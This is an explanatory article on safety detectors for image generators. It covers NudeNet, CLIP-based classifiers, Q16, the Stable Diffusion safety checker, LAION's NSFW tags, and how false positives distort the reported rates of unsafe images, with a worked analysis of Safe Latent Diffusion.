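# Image safety detectors for generative models and their limits

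## What is an image safety detector, and where does it act?

An image safety detector is a model that labels an image safe or unsafe, or gives it a score that someone can turn into a label. "Unsafe" means that the image breaks a policy, a company's or research group's written rules about which images it will not allow. Online platforms have long run such models on users' uploads to find violent or sexual photographs. Since about 2022, when programs that make images from written descriptions became good enough for wide use, companies have also placed detectors around these generators to stop unsafe images, and researchers have used detectors to estimate how often a generator produces one.

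### One request, five places to check it

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a friend and types "turn this into an oil painting of her swimming at sunset".

The earliest check is on the training data, before anyone uses the generator. A generator learns from a very large collection of captioned images, and its developers can run a detector over the collection and discard what it flags. LAION, which publishes large image datasets, used two detectors to report the unsafe photographs in its own collections, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a test of eight detectors on about 10,000 labelled pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also lists safety classifiers among the company's filters on training data.

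Checking the prompt when a request arrives takes the least computation. A text content filter (a blocklist, a classifier or a language model) reads the prompt and can refuse it before image generation begins. Such a filter is not an image safety detector because it does not examine images, and this limits what it can catch. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safe prompt can still lead to an unsafe image. The swimming request does not ask for nudity, but the generator may produce some anyway, and a user who does want nudity can ask for it in words that no blocklist contains.

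A detector can first act during input screening, which checks prompts and uploads before the generator runs. An uploaded photograph may break the policy by itself, or it may be harmless until combined with a particular instruction, so OpenAI analyses the two together.

Then the generator starts work. Most current generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a clean image and add random noise in many small steps until nothing of the image remains visible. At any step the picture is a mixture:

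noisy image = √a × clean image + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. The model receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. Generation runs the other way. The model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats, often for several dozen steps, until a new picture has emerged. The prompt steers every step. A text encoder first converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image in such a way that similar contents lie close together, and the model takes this list into account each time it predicts the noise. To save computation, most systems do all of this on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which a separate decoder expands into a full image at the end.

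The image forms gradually, so a detector can check it before it is complete. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) attaches a small classifier to the model's noise predictions and stops generation as soon as the classifier returns "unsafe". Yang and colleagues convert the half-finished latent into a rough image and run a detector on it. The ordinary decoder is too slow to run repeatedly, so they replaced it with a linear map, which cut the conversion from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory by more than 97%. They also had to train the detector on progressively noisier images, because detectors built for finished images did little better than guessing on intermediate ones.

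The last place a detector can act is on the finished image, just before the user sees it. A major advantage of output screening is that it checks what the user would actually get, however the request was worded. But by then the system has already used all the compute needed to generate the image. Products usually combine checks at several of these places. OpenAI's system card describes a check at every place except the generation process itself.

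### From pixels to a verdict

Many detectors are built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on image-caption pairs so that a picture and its caption receive nearby embeddings, while mismatched pairs end up far apart. The painting of the swimmer would lie close to the words "a woman in the sea" and farther from "a street fight". A detector needs only a small extra component that uses the embedding to classify a picture as safe or unsafe.

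Newer detectors often use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. One can show it the painting, state the rule and ask whether the painting breaks it. Google's ShieldGemma 2 works this way. Its input contains the image and one written policy, its answer must begin with "Yes" or "No", and its score comes from the probability the model gives "Yes" compared with "No" (ShieldGemma Team, *ShieldGemma 2*, 2025). In principle, a new policy requires only a new sentence in the prompt.

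The usual categories of unsafe image come from the policies of particular products. Many studies use the list in OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, an earlier generator. Qu and colleagues took eleven categories from it: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT Images 2.5 has nine headings, including extremism, but no separate heading for spam or health. ShieldGemma 2 comes with three policies, on sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. Its sexual policy concerns "explicit or graphic sexual acts", with erotic nudity as one example. The picture of the friend in her swimsuit clearly passes that policy, but it may well fail with NudeNet, an older open-source detector that looks for exposed body parts, so two detectors can disagree about a picture even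 when both are working correctly.

### Counting the errors

The system treats an image as unsafe when its score exceeds a threshold. Any threshold will miss some unsafe images and wrongly flag some safe ones, and the ratio of these mistakes depends heavily on how rare unsafe images are. For example, if 1% of 100,000 generated images are unsafe, a detector that catches 90% of the unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will miss 100 unsafe images and wrongly flag 4,950 safe ones.

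| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe images | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe images that it flags, 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, 900 of 5,850, or about 15%, so more than five in six flags are wrong. The detector is no worse at telling safe and unsafe images apart, but there are 99 safe images for every unsafe one, and flagging 5% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

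Accuracy hides this. The detector is right in about 95% of cases, but a program that never flagged anything would be right in 99%. Researchers therefore tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. In the example, F1 is 0.26. Qu and colleagues chose F1 because it reflects both false alarms and misses.

F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe images, so a detector with a high F1 on a benchmark can still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. About 40% of the labelled images in UnsafeBench are unsafe. On a collection with that proportion, the same detector, with the same recall and FPR, would have a precision of 92% and an F1 of 0.91.

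### A gate and a measuring instrument

As a gate, the detector acts on one image at a time, and each mistake affects someone. In the example, it lets 100 unsafe images through to users and blocks 4,950 harmless ones. An operator who finds this intolerable can raise the threshold. If a higher threshold lowers the FPR to 0.5% and recall to 70%, wrongful blocks drop to 495 and precision rises to 59%, but 300 unsafe images now get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the images show and who sees them. A service for children and a tool for medical illustrators would be unlikely to choose the same setting, which is the reason the ShieldGemma Team give for returning a continuous score and letting users set their own threshold.

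As a measuring instrument, the detector runs over a large batch of images, and the researcher cares about the share that it flags. Individual mistakes matter less here, because a miss and a false alarm cancel out in the total. What distorts the result is an excess of one over the other. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set out the arithmetic for Pinterest, where a multimodal language model labels samples of what users saw each day:

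measured rate = recall × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.85%, almost six times the true rate of 1%. When violations are rare, false positives dominate, and a modest loss of recall has little effect on the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, even an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. The higher threshold, which let three times as many unsafe pictures through the gate, would give a measured rate of 1.2%, much closer to the true 1%.

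The formula also shows that false positives make a safety improvement look smaller than it is. If a safety method halves a generator's true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.85%. One can recover the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by recall minus FPR, which gives 1% in this example. But this correction is sensitive to the assumed FPR, and a researcher who believed that the FPR was 4% would get 2.2%. It also assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for all kinds of image, so Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating them on a sample drawn in the same way as the images under study.

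Most research on generators avoids the rarity problem, at least at the start, by using prompts written to provoke unsafe pictures, so a large share of the images are unsafe. That share is a poor guide to ordinary use, as OpenAI warns about its own test figures. The measured rate also depends heavily on the detector. In their paper on *TEA*, a method for removing nudity from generators, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored the same FLUX.1-dev images with two detectors. On one set of hostile prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images, while LlavaGuard, a VLM trained to apply a safety policy, rated 11.5% unsafe for sexual content or nudity. After treatment with TEA, the figures were 12.2% and 0.3%. Both detectors showed a large improvement, but their rates differed greatly. When the researchers looked at treated images that NudeNet still flagged, they found clothed people with bare shoulders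 or midriffs. LlavaGuard makes errors too, so its figures are not ground truth. Still, the pattern fits the formula's prediction that the better a safety method works, the larger the share of false positives among the images still flagged.

Papers also run NudeNet at different thresholds, so their flag rates are not directly comparable. Farashah and colleagues used 0.6 on most prompt sets and 0.45 on the one just described. To reduce false positives, *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 0.7 and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8. *Beyond the Safety Tax* also follows a common practice of counting an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16, a CLIP-based detector for a broader range of content, flags it. This catches more unsafe images but includes the false positives of both detectors. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665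 for the pair on the categories it covers.

A detector's bias can differ between generators and so change their ranking. Kil, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ASCG*, found that NudeNet flags swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe and passes unrecognisable noise as safe, so a safety method can score well by ruining the image. On one set of hostile prompts, NudeNet flagged 68.4% of the images from the unmodified generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 11.4% after a method called RECE had edited the model. But Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM, classified 45.6% of the RECE images as no longer showing what the prompt described.

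Kil and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because it includes their own method, also called ASCG, and the two detectors give very different results for it. NudeNet flagged 69.6% of its images on the same prompts, slightly more than for the untreated generator. By Qwen3-VL's classification, full nudity fell from 74.7% to 8.9%, while partial nudity, which Kil and colleagues count as a success, rose from 10.1% to 44.3%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether partial nudity is unsafe, and a reader who thinks it is has reason to be less impressed.

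Some safety methods also use a detector's score to steer the generator as it works. The generator may then learn only to satisfy that detector, including its blind spots, so scoring the images with the same detector can be misleading. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) acknowledges that using NudeNet for both steering and scoring is circular and can bias the reported safety, and it adds two vision-language models as independent judges. One of them, GPT-4o, declined to score some of the unsafe images, and the paper counts every refusal as a detection.

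## How do detectors built on image features work?

Until about 2024, most detectors had two parts. The first converted a picture into numerical features, such as a CLIP embedding, and the second used those features to decide whether the picture was unsafe. Developers differed mainly in how much of this they trained themselves. NudeNet is a whole network trained to recognise nudity, while the safety checker in Stable Diffusion uses OpenAI's CLIP without further training. People still use these detectors, partly because they are free and need little computing power.

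### A network trained from scratch

The version of NudeNet that Qu and colleagues tested uses Xception, a standard convolutional network. This kind of network slides small grids of weights across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches them. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures, shapes and eventually body parts. The weights start out random. For each labelled training picture, an algorithm compares the network's output with the label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

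Training these detectors takes many labelled images. notAI-tech, the group behind NudeNet, trained its first model for finding body parts on 12,000 images labelled by people. It trained the second on 160,000 images labelled entirely by software, which relied partly on heat maps showing which regions of an image led a classifier to its decision. Qu and colleagues give about the same number for the NudeNet classifier. Automatic labelling made a much larger training set practical, but the network also learns any mistake that the labelling software makes consistently.

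*NudeNet*'s package description lists two tools. One classifies a whole picture as sexually explicit or not. The other locates body parts and reports whether each is exposed or covered. Its classes include bellies and armpits as well as buttocks, so users have to decide which classes count as unsafe. The current release, from notAI.tech, finds body parts. Its developer calls it the best open-source option for nudity detection and is looking for help maintaining it.

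### A small classifier on CLIP embeddings

CLIP made most of this training unnecessary, because OpenAI had already trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, about 2,500 times as many pictures as NudeNet's 160,000. A developer can leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

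score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A score above zero means "unsafe". The weights define a flat boundary through the embedding space, with pictures classified as unsafe on one side. For an embedding of 768 numbers, training has to find only 768 weights and the constant b, so even a few hundred labelled pictures can be enough to train a useful detector.

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) present MultiHeaded, a detector with a separate linear classifier for each of five categories of unsafe image: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. All five classifiers take the same CLIP embedding as input. The team trained the detector on 800 labelled images, all made by generators such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers still use MultiHeaded to measure how often generators produce unsafe images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared ordinary diffusion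 models with generators built on multimodal language models, using a moderation API as its main classifier and MultiHeaded as a check. By both measures, the second group produced unsafe images more often.

LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) scores images from 0 to 1 for sexual content ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work"). It passes an image's CLIP embedding through a small neural network. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* documentation, the network converts the embedding's 768 numbers to 64, then 512, then 256 and finally one. It has about 214,000 weights, compared with 428 million in the CLIP model that supplies the embedding. The extra layers allow the boundary between safe and unsafe images to bend, unlike a linear classifier's boundary.

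To get enough training pictures, LAION searched one of its own datasets with CLIP. *LAION-5B* (2022), its paper on a later dataset, reports that the researchers chose keywords for five classes ("neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy", the last three counted as NSFW) and collected images whose embeddings were close to those of the keywords. Images added from two art collections brought the total to 682,000. CLIP therefore supplied both the features and most of the labels. If CLIP places some harmless pictures close to the word "porn", the detector learns to repeat the mistake, and only a test set labelled by people can reveal it.

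LAION manually checked a test set of 1,000 images per class. A convolutional network trained on the same data caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. These figures are for LAION's first attempt, not the CLIP-based detector that replaced it.

The CLIP-based version was attractive because it could score billions of images with little extra computation. LAION had already computed the image embeddings to make its dataset searchable, which took 32 graphics processors about a week, so scoring the images meant running only the small network.

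### Learned prompts

CLIP can also classify pictures without any labelled examples. The user writes two sentences, such as "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative", and checks which one's embedding is closer to the picture's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method's weakness is that nobody knows which sentences work best.

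Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, used an algorithm to find better prompts. They named their detector Q16 after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. The question asks whether the data contain anything that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". They wanted to help people answer it for datasets too large to inspect by hand.

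The researchers derived their labels from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). They classed the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as "inappropriate" and used the 712 images above 3.5 as counterexamples. They left out the 1,267 in between.

Training starts with the "positive" and "negative" sentences. CLIP's text encoder converts each into an embedding once, and from then on the algorithm changes those two lists of numbers directly. CLIP itself stays as it was. For each training image, the algorithm computes the similarity s₁ to the "inappropriate" embedding and s₂ to the other one, and converts them into a probability:

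p(inappropriate) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

The loss is the average of −log p(correct class), which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Suppose raters judged an image inappropriate, but s₁ is 0.20 and s₂ is 0.23 (invented numbers). Gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the loss, then moves the first embedding a little towards the image and the second a little away from it. After many such steps over the training set, the two embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence that a person could write. Q16 classifies a new image by picking the closer embedding.

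Comparing two cosine similarities amounts to checking which side of a flat boundary the picture lies on, so the finished Q16 has the same form as a linear classifier. But its training starts from sentences that already roughly separate the classes, which helps when labels are scarce. With only 60 training images, its accuracy on SMID was above 90%. With about 1,500 it reached 96.3%, compared with 78% to 85% for networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Part of that gap comes from CLIP's training data, since a CLIP model with the same architecture as the ImageNet networks reached 90.6%. All of these figures come from images with clear ratings and exclude the 43% of SMID that raters placed in the middle, where a detector would presumably struggle most.

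Schramowski and colleagues then ran Q16 over ImageNet, using a stricter version whose inappropriate examples all had ratings below 1.5. It flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million images. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. Few people would remove these from a dataset for recognising objects, but Q16 also found Nazi symbols, a bathtub stained with blood and misogynistic pictures that an earlier manual survey had missed. The researchers recommended that people review the flagged images before deleting any, because Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated SMID.

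SMID also contains little or no explicit nudity, which matters a great deal for image generators. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) report that Q16 performs worse on explicit nudity, so they combined it with NudeNet. Q16 still flagged some pictures of exposed genitals in ImageNet, and pornography was a prominent theme among the images it flagged in LAION-5B. CLIP may place much pornography near the scenes of degradation and exploitation that SMID does contain. But with hardly any nude images in either class, Q16 could not learn from its training where acceptable nudity ends, so it has little basis for telling a life drawing from pornography.

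### Similarity to fixed concepts

The safety checker in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, uses no labelled pictures. Its developers added it three days before the public release and did not document how it worked. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed its design from the public code.

CLIP converts the finished picture into an embedding. The checker then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 fixed ones, each made by running a word or short phrase through CLIP's text encoder. Each of the 17 has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image instead. CLIP similarities between a picture and a text are rarely high, even when the two match, so these thresholds are not as low as they look. When LAION filtered its English data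 with a smaller CLIP model, it accepted a caption as matching its image if their similarity was at least 0.28.

Three further "special care" concepts describe children. A picture that comes close to one of these is not blocked for that reason alone, but the checker becomes stricter about the other 17. The code that Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, quotes shows how:

score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

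The adjustment is normally 0 and rises to 0.01 after a special-care match, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Any concept score above zero blocks the picture. (The pseudocode that Rando and colleagues printed has this step reversed, but their description in words is correct.)

The example below uses the oil painting of a friend swimming at sunset. The thresholds are real, but the similarities are invented. In the last column, the painting also shows a family on the beach, and its similarity to "young child" is 0.23, above that concept's threshold of 0.22. The other similarities stay the same to keep the example simple.

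| Concept | Threshold | Similarity (invented) | Score, swimmer alone | Score, with family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sexual" | 0.18 | 0.172 | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| "nude" | 0.19 | 0.186 | −0.004 | +0.006 |
| "explicit content" | 0.19 | 0.141 | −0.049 | −0.039 |

The checker passes the first painting but blocks the second, which is no more indecent, because two scores that were just below zero for the first are just above zero for the second.

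Outsiders could not easily predict such decisions, because the developers published the concepts only as embeddings. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. The researchers compared the embeddings with those of candidate words and identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two approximately. A list in one of LAION's code repositories later confirmed their results. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and in the researchers' trials the checker let violent images through. It also placed no limits on pictures of real people. Rando and colleagues argued that the secrecy did more harm than good, because developers who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not know that they needed a separate check for violence.

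The checker also inherits the associations CLIP has learned. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP evidently places pictures of Trump close to the term "nsfw". Boykis discovered the checker when it blocked a picture of dolphins.

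### Labelling the LAION datasets

Detectors like these also determined what people knew about the images that generators learned from. In 2021, LAION released LAION-400M, a set of about 414 million image-caption pairs collected automatically from the public web. Each pair was tagged "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW" for sexual content. The detectors described above did not exist yet or were not used, and LAION derived the tags directly from CLIP. It reported that fewer than 1% of the images were NSFW and said that the tags erred on the side of false alarms.

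Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had good reason to doubt LAION's NSFW tags. Harmless searches of the dataset, for words such as "Desi" (South Asian), "nun" or "Latina", kept returning pornography. To test the tags, they took all the entries whose captions contained one of these words and counted how many also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. For "Desi", 11,782 of 34,516 did. LAION's tags marked 164 of those 11,782 as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be. For "Latina", the tags marked 918 of 10,658 as NSFW.

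These counts do not measure the tags' recall, because the list of sexual terms included everyday words such as "hot" and "adult", and Birhane and colleagues found many innocent pictures with obscene captions. But the gap is too large for such mismatches to explain easily. Even if only a tenth of the 11,782 "Desi" images were explicit, the tags would have missed at least 86% of those. The researchers concluded that the tags were unreliable and that curators should check images and captions together.

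LAION responded with better labels in LAION-5B, its 2022 successor with 5.85 billion pairs. It scored the images with Q16 and a new NSFW detector, which flagged 3% of them, or about 175 million. Q16 mostly flagged images of people, often with pornography, weapons or violence, but it could also flag Halloween costumes and comics. The NSFW detector's 3% may include many false positives. At its measured error rate, LAION's first network would have flagged more than 3% of a collection with no sexual images.

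LAION left the flagged images in the dataset so that researchers could study them and users could choose for themselves. In the main text of the *LAION-5B* paper, it warns readers not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe subset, but in an appendix it says it is confident that they remove almost everything unsafe. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the developers of the first Stable Diffusion did not use the tags to exclude anything. They did filter out sexual content before training version 2.

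LAION had also used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal images during collection, but links to suspected child sexual abuse material were later found in the dataset. LAION then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION worked with child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links by matching the dataset against more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and web addresses. Matching produces few false alarms, but it can only find material that somebody has already identified. A detector makes more mistakes but can recognise new images, so the two methods complement each other.

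Developers still screen training data with detectors from this period. The *NSFW Classifier* in NVIDIA's software for preparing datasets is LAION's small network.

### What the training data can teach

NudeNet works directly from pixels, so in principle it can learn any visible distinction that its labels mark, including details that a CLIP embedding loses. But its labels cover only sexual content, so even a million more images of the same kind would improve its detection of nudity and not of knives or swastikas.

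A detector built on CLIP cannot separate two pictures that CLIP gives the same embedding, however many labelled images it is trained on. But CLIP's embeddings can let it generalise from a few examples. MultiHeaded's 800 training images average at most 160 for each of its five categories, which is far too few to show every hateful symbol or form of violence. It can recognise the missing ones only if CLIP places them near its training examples. Those examples all came from early generators, while Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector learned mainly from photographs and human-made drawings. Qu and colleagues found that generated images tend to be noisier and more complex than those from the web, so neither kind of training set fully represents the other.

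Q16 is also limited because its labels are average ratings. If half the raters give a picture a 1 and the other half a 5, its average is 3, and it is dropped from the training data along with the pictures that nobody felt strongly about. Q16 thus learns mostly from pictures on which raters leaned the same way. The ratings came from studies in the United States, so the training data doesn't show how people elsewhere would judge the pictures.

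The Stable Diffusion checker has no training examples, so developers cannot correct it by supplying better ones. With a trained classifier, a developer could label the blocked swimsuit pictures "safe" and retrain. With the checker, the developer can only change a concept or raise its threshold, and a higher threshold loosens the check for every other picture too. Extending the checker is easier in principle. To cover violence, a developer could add the embedding of a suitable phrase and choose a threshold without collecting training pictures, although finding a good threshold would still require some test pictures.

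Running several of these detectors together covers more categories, but their errors are not independent. LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion checker and the default version of Q16 all use the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14. If that model produces a misleading embedding for a picture, all three can misclassify it.

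## What did Schramowski et al. (2023) measure, and how far can their detectors be trusted?

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues used Q16 and NudeNet together to estimate how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces inappropriate images and how much their own method lowers that rate. Errors in either detector affect both estimates. Other researchers still use the paper's prompts, but often with different rules about what counts as unsafe.

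### Prompts from real users

The test set, I2P (short for "inappropriate image prompts"), contains 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a collection of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched Lexica for 26 terms describing these categories, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism", took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each term and removed duplicates. They had first tried prompts from a benchmark for toxic text, but Stable Diffusion mostly produced pictures of jumbled letters from those.

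Lexica finds images by comparing CLIP embeddings, so a prompt in I2P does not necessarily produce an inappropriate picture. An automatic text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

The researchers generated ten images for each prompt, or about 47,000 for each version of the generator. They counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or if NudeNet found exposed genitalia. They did not count NudeNet's detections of bare breasts, although Q16 could still flag those images. They left out Stable Diffusion's own safety checker because of its high false positive rate, but considered the checker good enough for warning users.

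### Steering instead of blocking

The method they tested, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), changes a picture while it is being generated. It is meant to leave out the inappropriate parts and keep the rest close to the original request, whereas a safety checker replaces a flagged picture with a black one. SLD needs no extra training because it relies on what the generator has already learned about words such as "nudity" and "blood".

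SLD extends a technique that most diffusion models already use to follow the prompt. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once without the prompt (n₀) and once with it (nₚ). The difference between the two shows which way the prompt pulls the picture, and the system exaggerates that pull by a factor g:

guided noise = n₀ + g(nₚ − n₀)

SLD adds a third prediction, nᵤ, for a fixed text that lists 20 unwanted things, from "hate" and "nudity" to "vandalism" and "weapons". It uses this prediction to compute a safety term, γ, and subtracts it:

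guided noise = n₀ + g(nₚ − n₀ − γ)

γ = μ(nᵤ − n₀) + momentum

Each prediction is a long list of numbers, one for every number in the latent, and SLD works out μ separately for each. Where nₚ − nᵤ is at or above a threshold, μ is 0 and SLD adds no new correction. Elsewhere, μ is the size of that difference times a safety scale, up to a limit of 1. (The printed equation has a minimum of 1 instead, but the text describes a limit.)

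For example, suppose g = 7.5, the threshold is 0.025, the scale is 2,000 and there is no momentum, with invented predictions n₀ = 0.10, nₚ = 0.30 and nᵤ = 0.32. The difference nₚ − nᵤ is −0.02, which is below the threshold. Multiplying its size by 2,000 gives 40, so μ is capped at 1. This makes γ 0.22 and changes the guided noise from 1.60 to −0.05, cancelling the prompt's effect at that point. If nₚ were 0.40, the difference would be 0.08, above the threshold, and SLD would change nothing.

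A higher threshold makes SLD correct more of the numbers, and a higher scale makes each correction stronger until it reaches the limit. SLD does not intervene during the early warm-up steps, so that the overall composition can form. Momentum carries over part of the correction from earlier steps, so the correction is stronger where the picture keeps moving in the same unwanted direction.

The researchers proposed four combinations of these values. The weak setting starts after 15 steps, has a threshold of 0 and uses no momentum. The maximum setting starts immediately with a threshold of 1, so it corrects almost everything and can produce a very different picture. When a prompt led to nudity, the medium setting might add a bikini, while the two stronger settings might add something more like a dress.

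SLD produces an image but does not classify it as safe or unsafe, so it is not a detector and cannot screen uploads or count unsafe requests. Its threshold applies to numbers inside the generator rather than to a score for the image. For sensitive uses, such as products for children, the researchers recommended also running a safety checker on the output.

### What the detectors counted

The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged. The "negative prompt" column shows results for a simpler alternative to SLD. This method replaces the empty prompt with the list of unwanted things, which steers the whole image away from them at every step.

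| Category | Unmodified | Negative prompt | SLD, strong | SLD, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Harassment | 34 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Sexual content | 35 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Illegal activity | 34 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Overall | 39 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

SLD's weak setting left 29% and its medium setting 19%, so a negative prompt did about as well as the medium setting.

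The researchers also used NudeNet to look for ethnic bias. They had Stable Diffusion generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body". NudeNet detected exposed genitalia in more than 75% of the images for Japan, compared with an average of 35% across the countries. The training data showed a similar pattern: about 90% of the 100 images in LAION's English dataset closest to "japanese body" contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22%. SLD's strong setting reduced the share of generated images with exposed genitalia to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Countries with more of these images before SLD was applied still tended to have more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

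A false positive rate that is the same for every country cannot create a gap between countries, so the comparison depends less on NudeNet's accuracy than the individual percentages do. The comparison would be misleading if NudeNet wrongly flagged some ethnic groups more often than others, but the difference in error rates would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 75% and 35%.

The researchers repeated both tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed sexual images from its training data. In the country test, average nudity fell to 12%. But the flag rate for I2P's sexual prompts fell only from 35% to 29%, possibly because Q16 flagged many of those images for something other than nudity. The overall flag rate was 40%, slightly higher than before.

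### Correcting for false positives

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that Q16 is "rather conservative" and flags some harmless pictures. They put the false positive rate of the combined detectors at roughly the rate left under SLD's maximum setting, which is 9% overall. The correction introduced earlier, (measured rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR), also needs a recall, which the paper does not give. Assuming 0.90, the estimated true rates are:

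- **Unmodified generator:** (0.39 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09) = 0.37
- **SLD, strong:** (0.13 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09) = 0.05
- **SLD, maximum:** (0.09 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09) = 0

The correction barely changes the figure for the unmodified generator but cuts the figure for SLD's strong setting by more than half. This raises the estimated reduction in inappropriate images from 67% to 87%.

The zero is an assumption, because setting the FPR equal to the flag rate at the maximum setting assumes that SLD removed all unsafe content there. If a detector flags unsafe images more often than safe ones, its overall flag rate cannot be lower than its FPR, so the FPR on those images was at most about 9%. If the FPR was 5%, the three true rates would be 40%, 9% and 5%.

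The correction also assumes constant error rates, which is doubtful here. Schramowski and colleagues suspected that stronger guidance made pictures more cheerful, with more happy pets, for example. Q16 was trained on moral ratings, so it probably flags happy pets less often than the harmless but gloomy scenes that the unmodified generator makes from prompts about suffering. If the false positive rate for the unmodified generator was 20%, its true rate of inappropriate images would be 27%, not 37%.

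Q16's recall also varies with the type of content. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Q16 on generated images that people had already identified as risky. It flagged between 79% and 95% of those showing weapons, blood, drugs, theft or terrifying scenes, but only 21% of those showing illegal trade and 30% of those with other illegal content. This matters for I2P's illegal activity category, where the FPR can be at most about 6%. At that FPR, correcting the measured 34% gives 37% if recall is 0.82, the average for drugs and theft, and 58% if it is 0.54, the average for all four kinds of illegal content. The first is probably closer, since drug use and theft were among I2P's search terms, but the range leaves the true figure very uncertain.

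False positives have an even larger effect on the paper's worst-case measure, the expected share of images flagged for the worst of 25 I2P prompts. The researchers estimated this share at 96%. Under SLD's maximum setting it was still 60%, even though the detectors flagged only 9% of all images. Q16 repeatedly flags harmless images from some prompts, which makes those prompts more likely to be the worst of the 25. A larger set of prompts is more likely to include at least one of them. The researchers noticed the problem and questioned whether the measure is suitable for large numbers of prompts.

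The test also depends on CLIP at every stage, which no such correction can fix. Lexica's search used CLIP to find the prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to process them, and Q16 uses CLIP to score the resulting images. If CLIP represents some kind of harm poorly, I2P may contain few examples of it, and Q16 may miss those.

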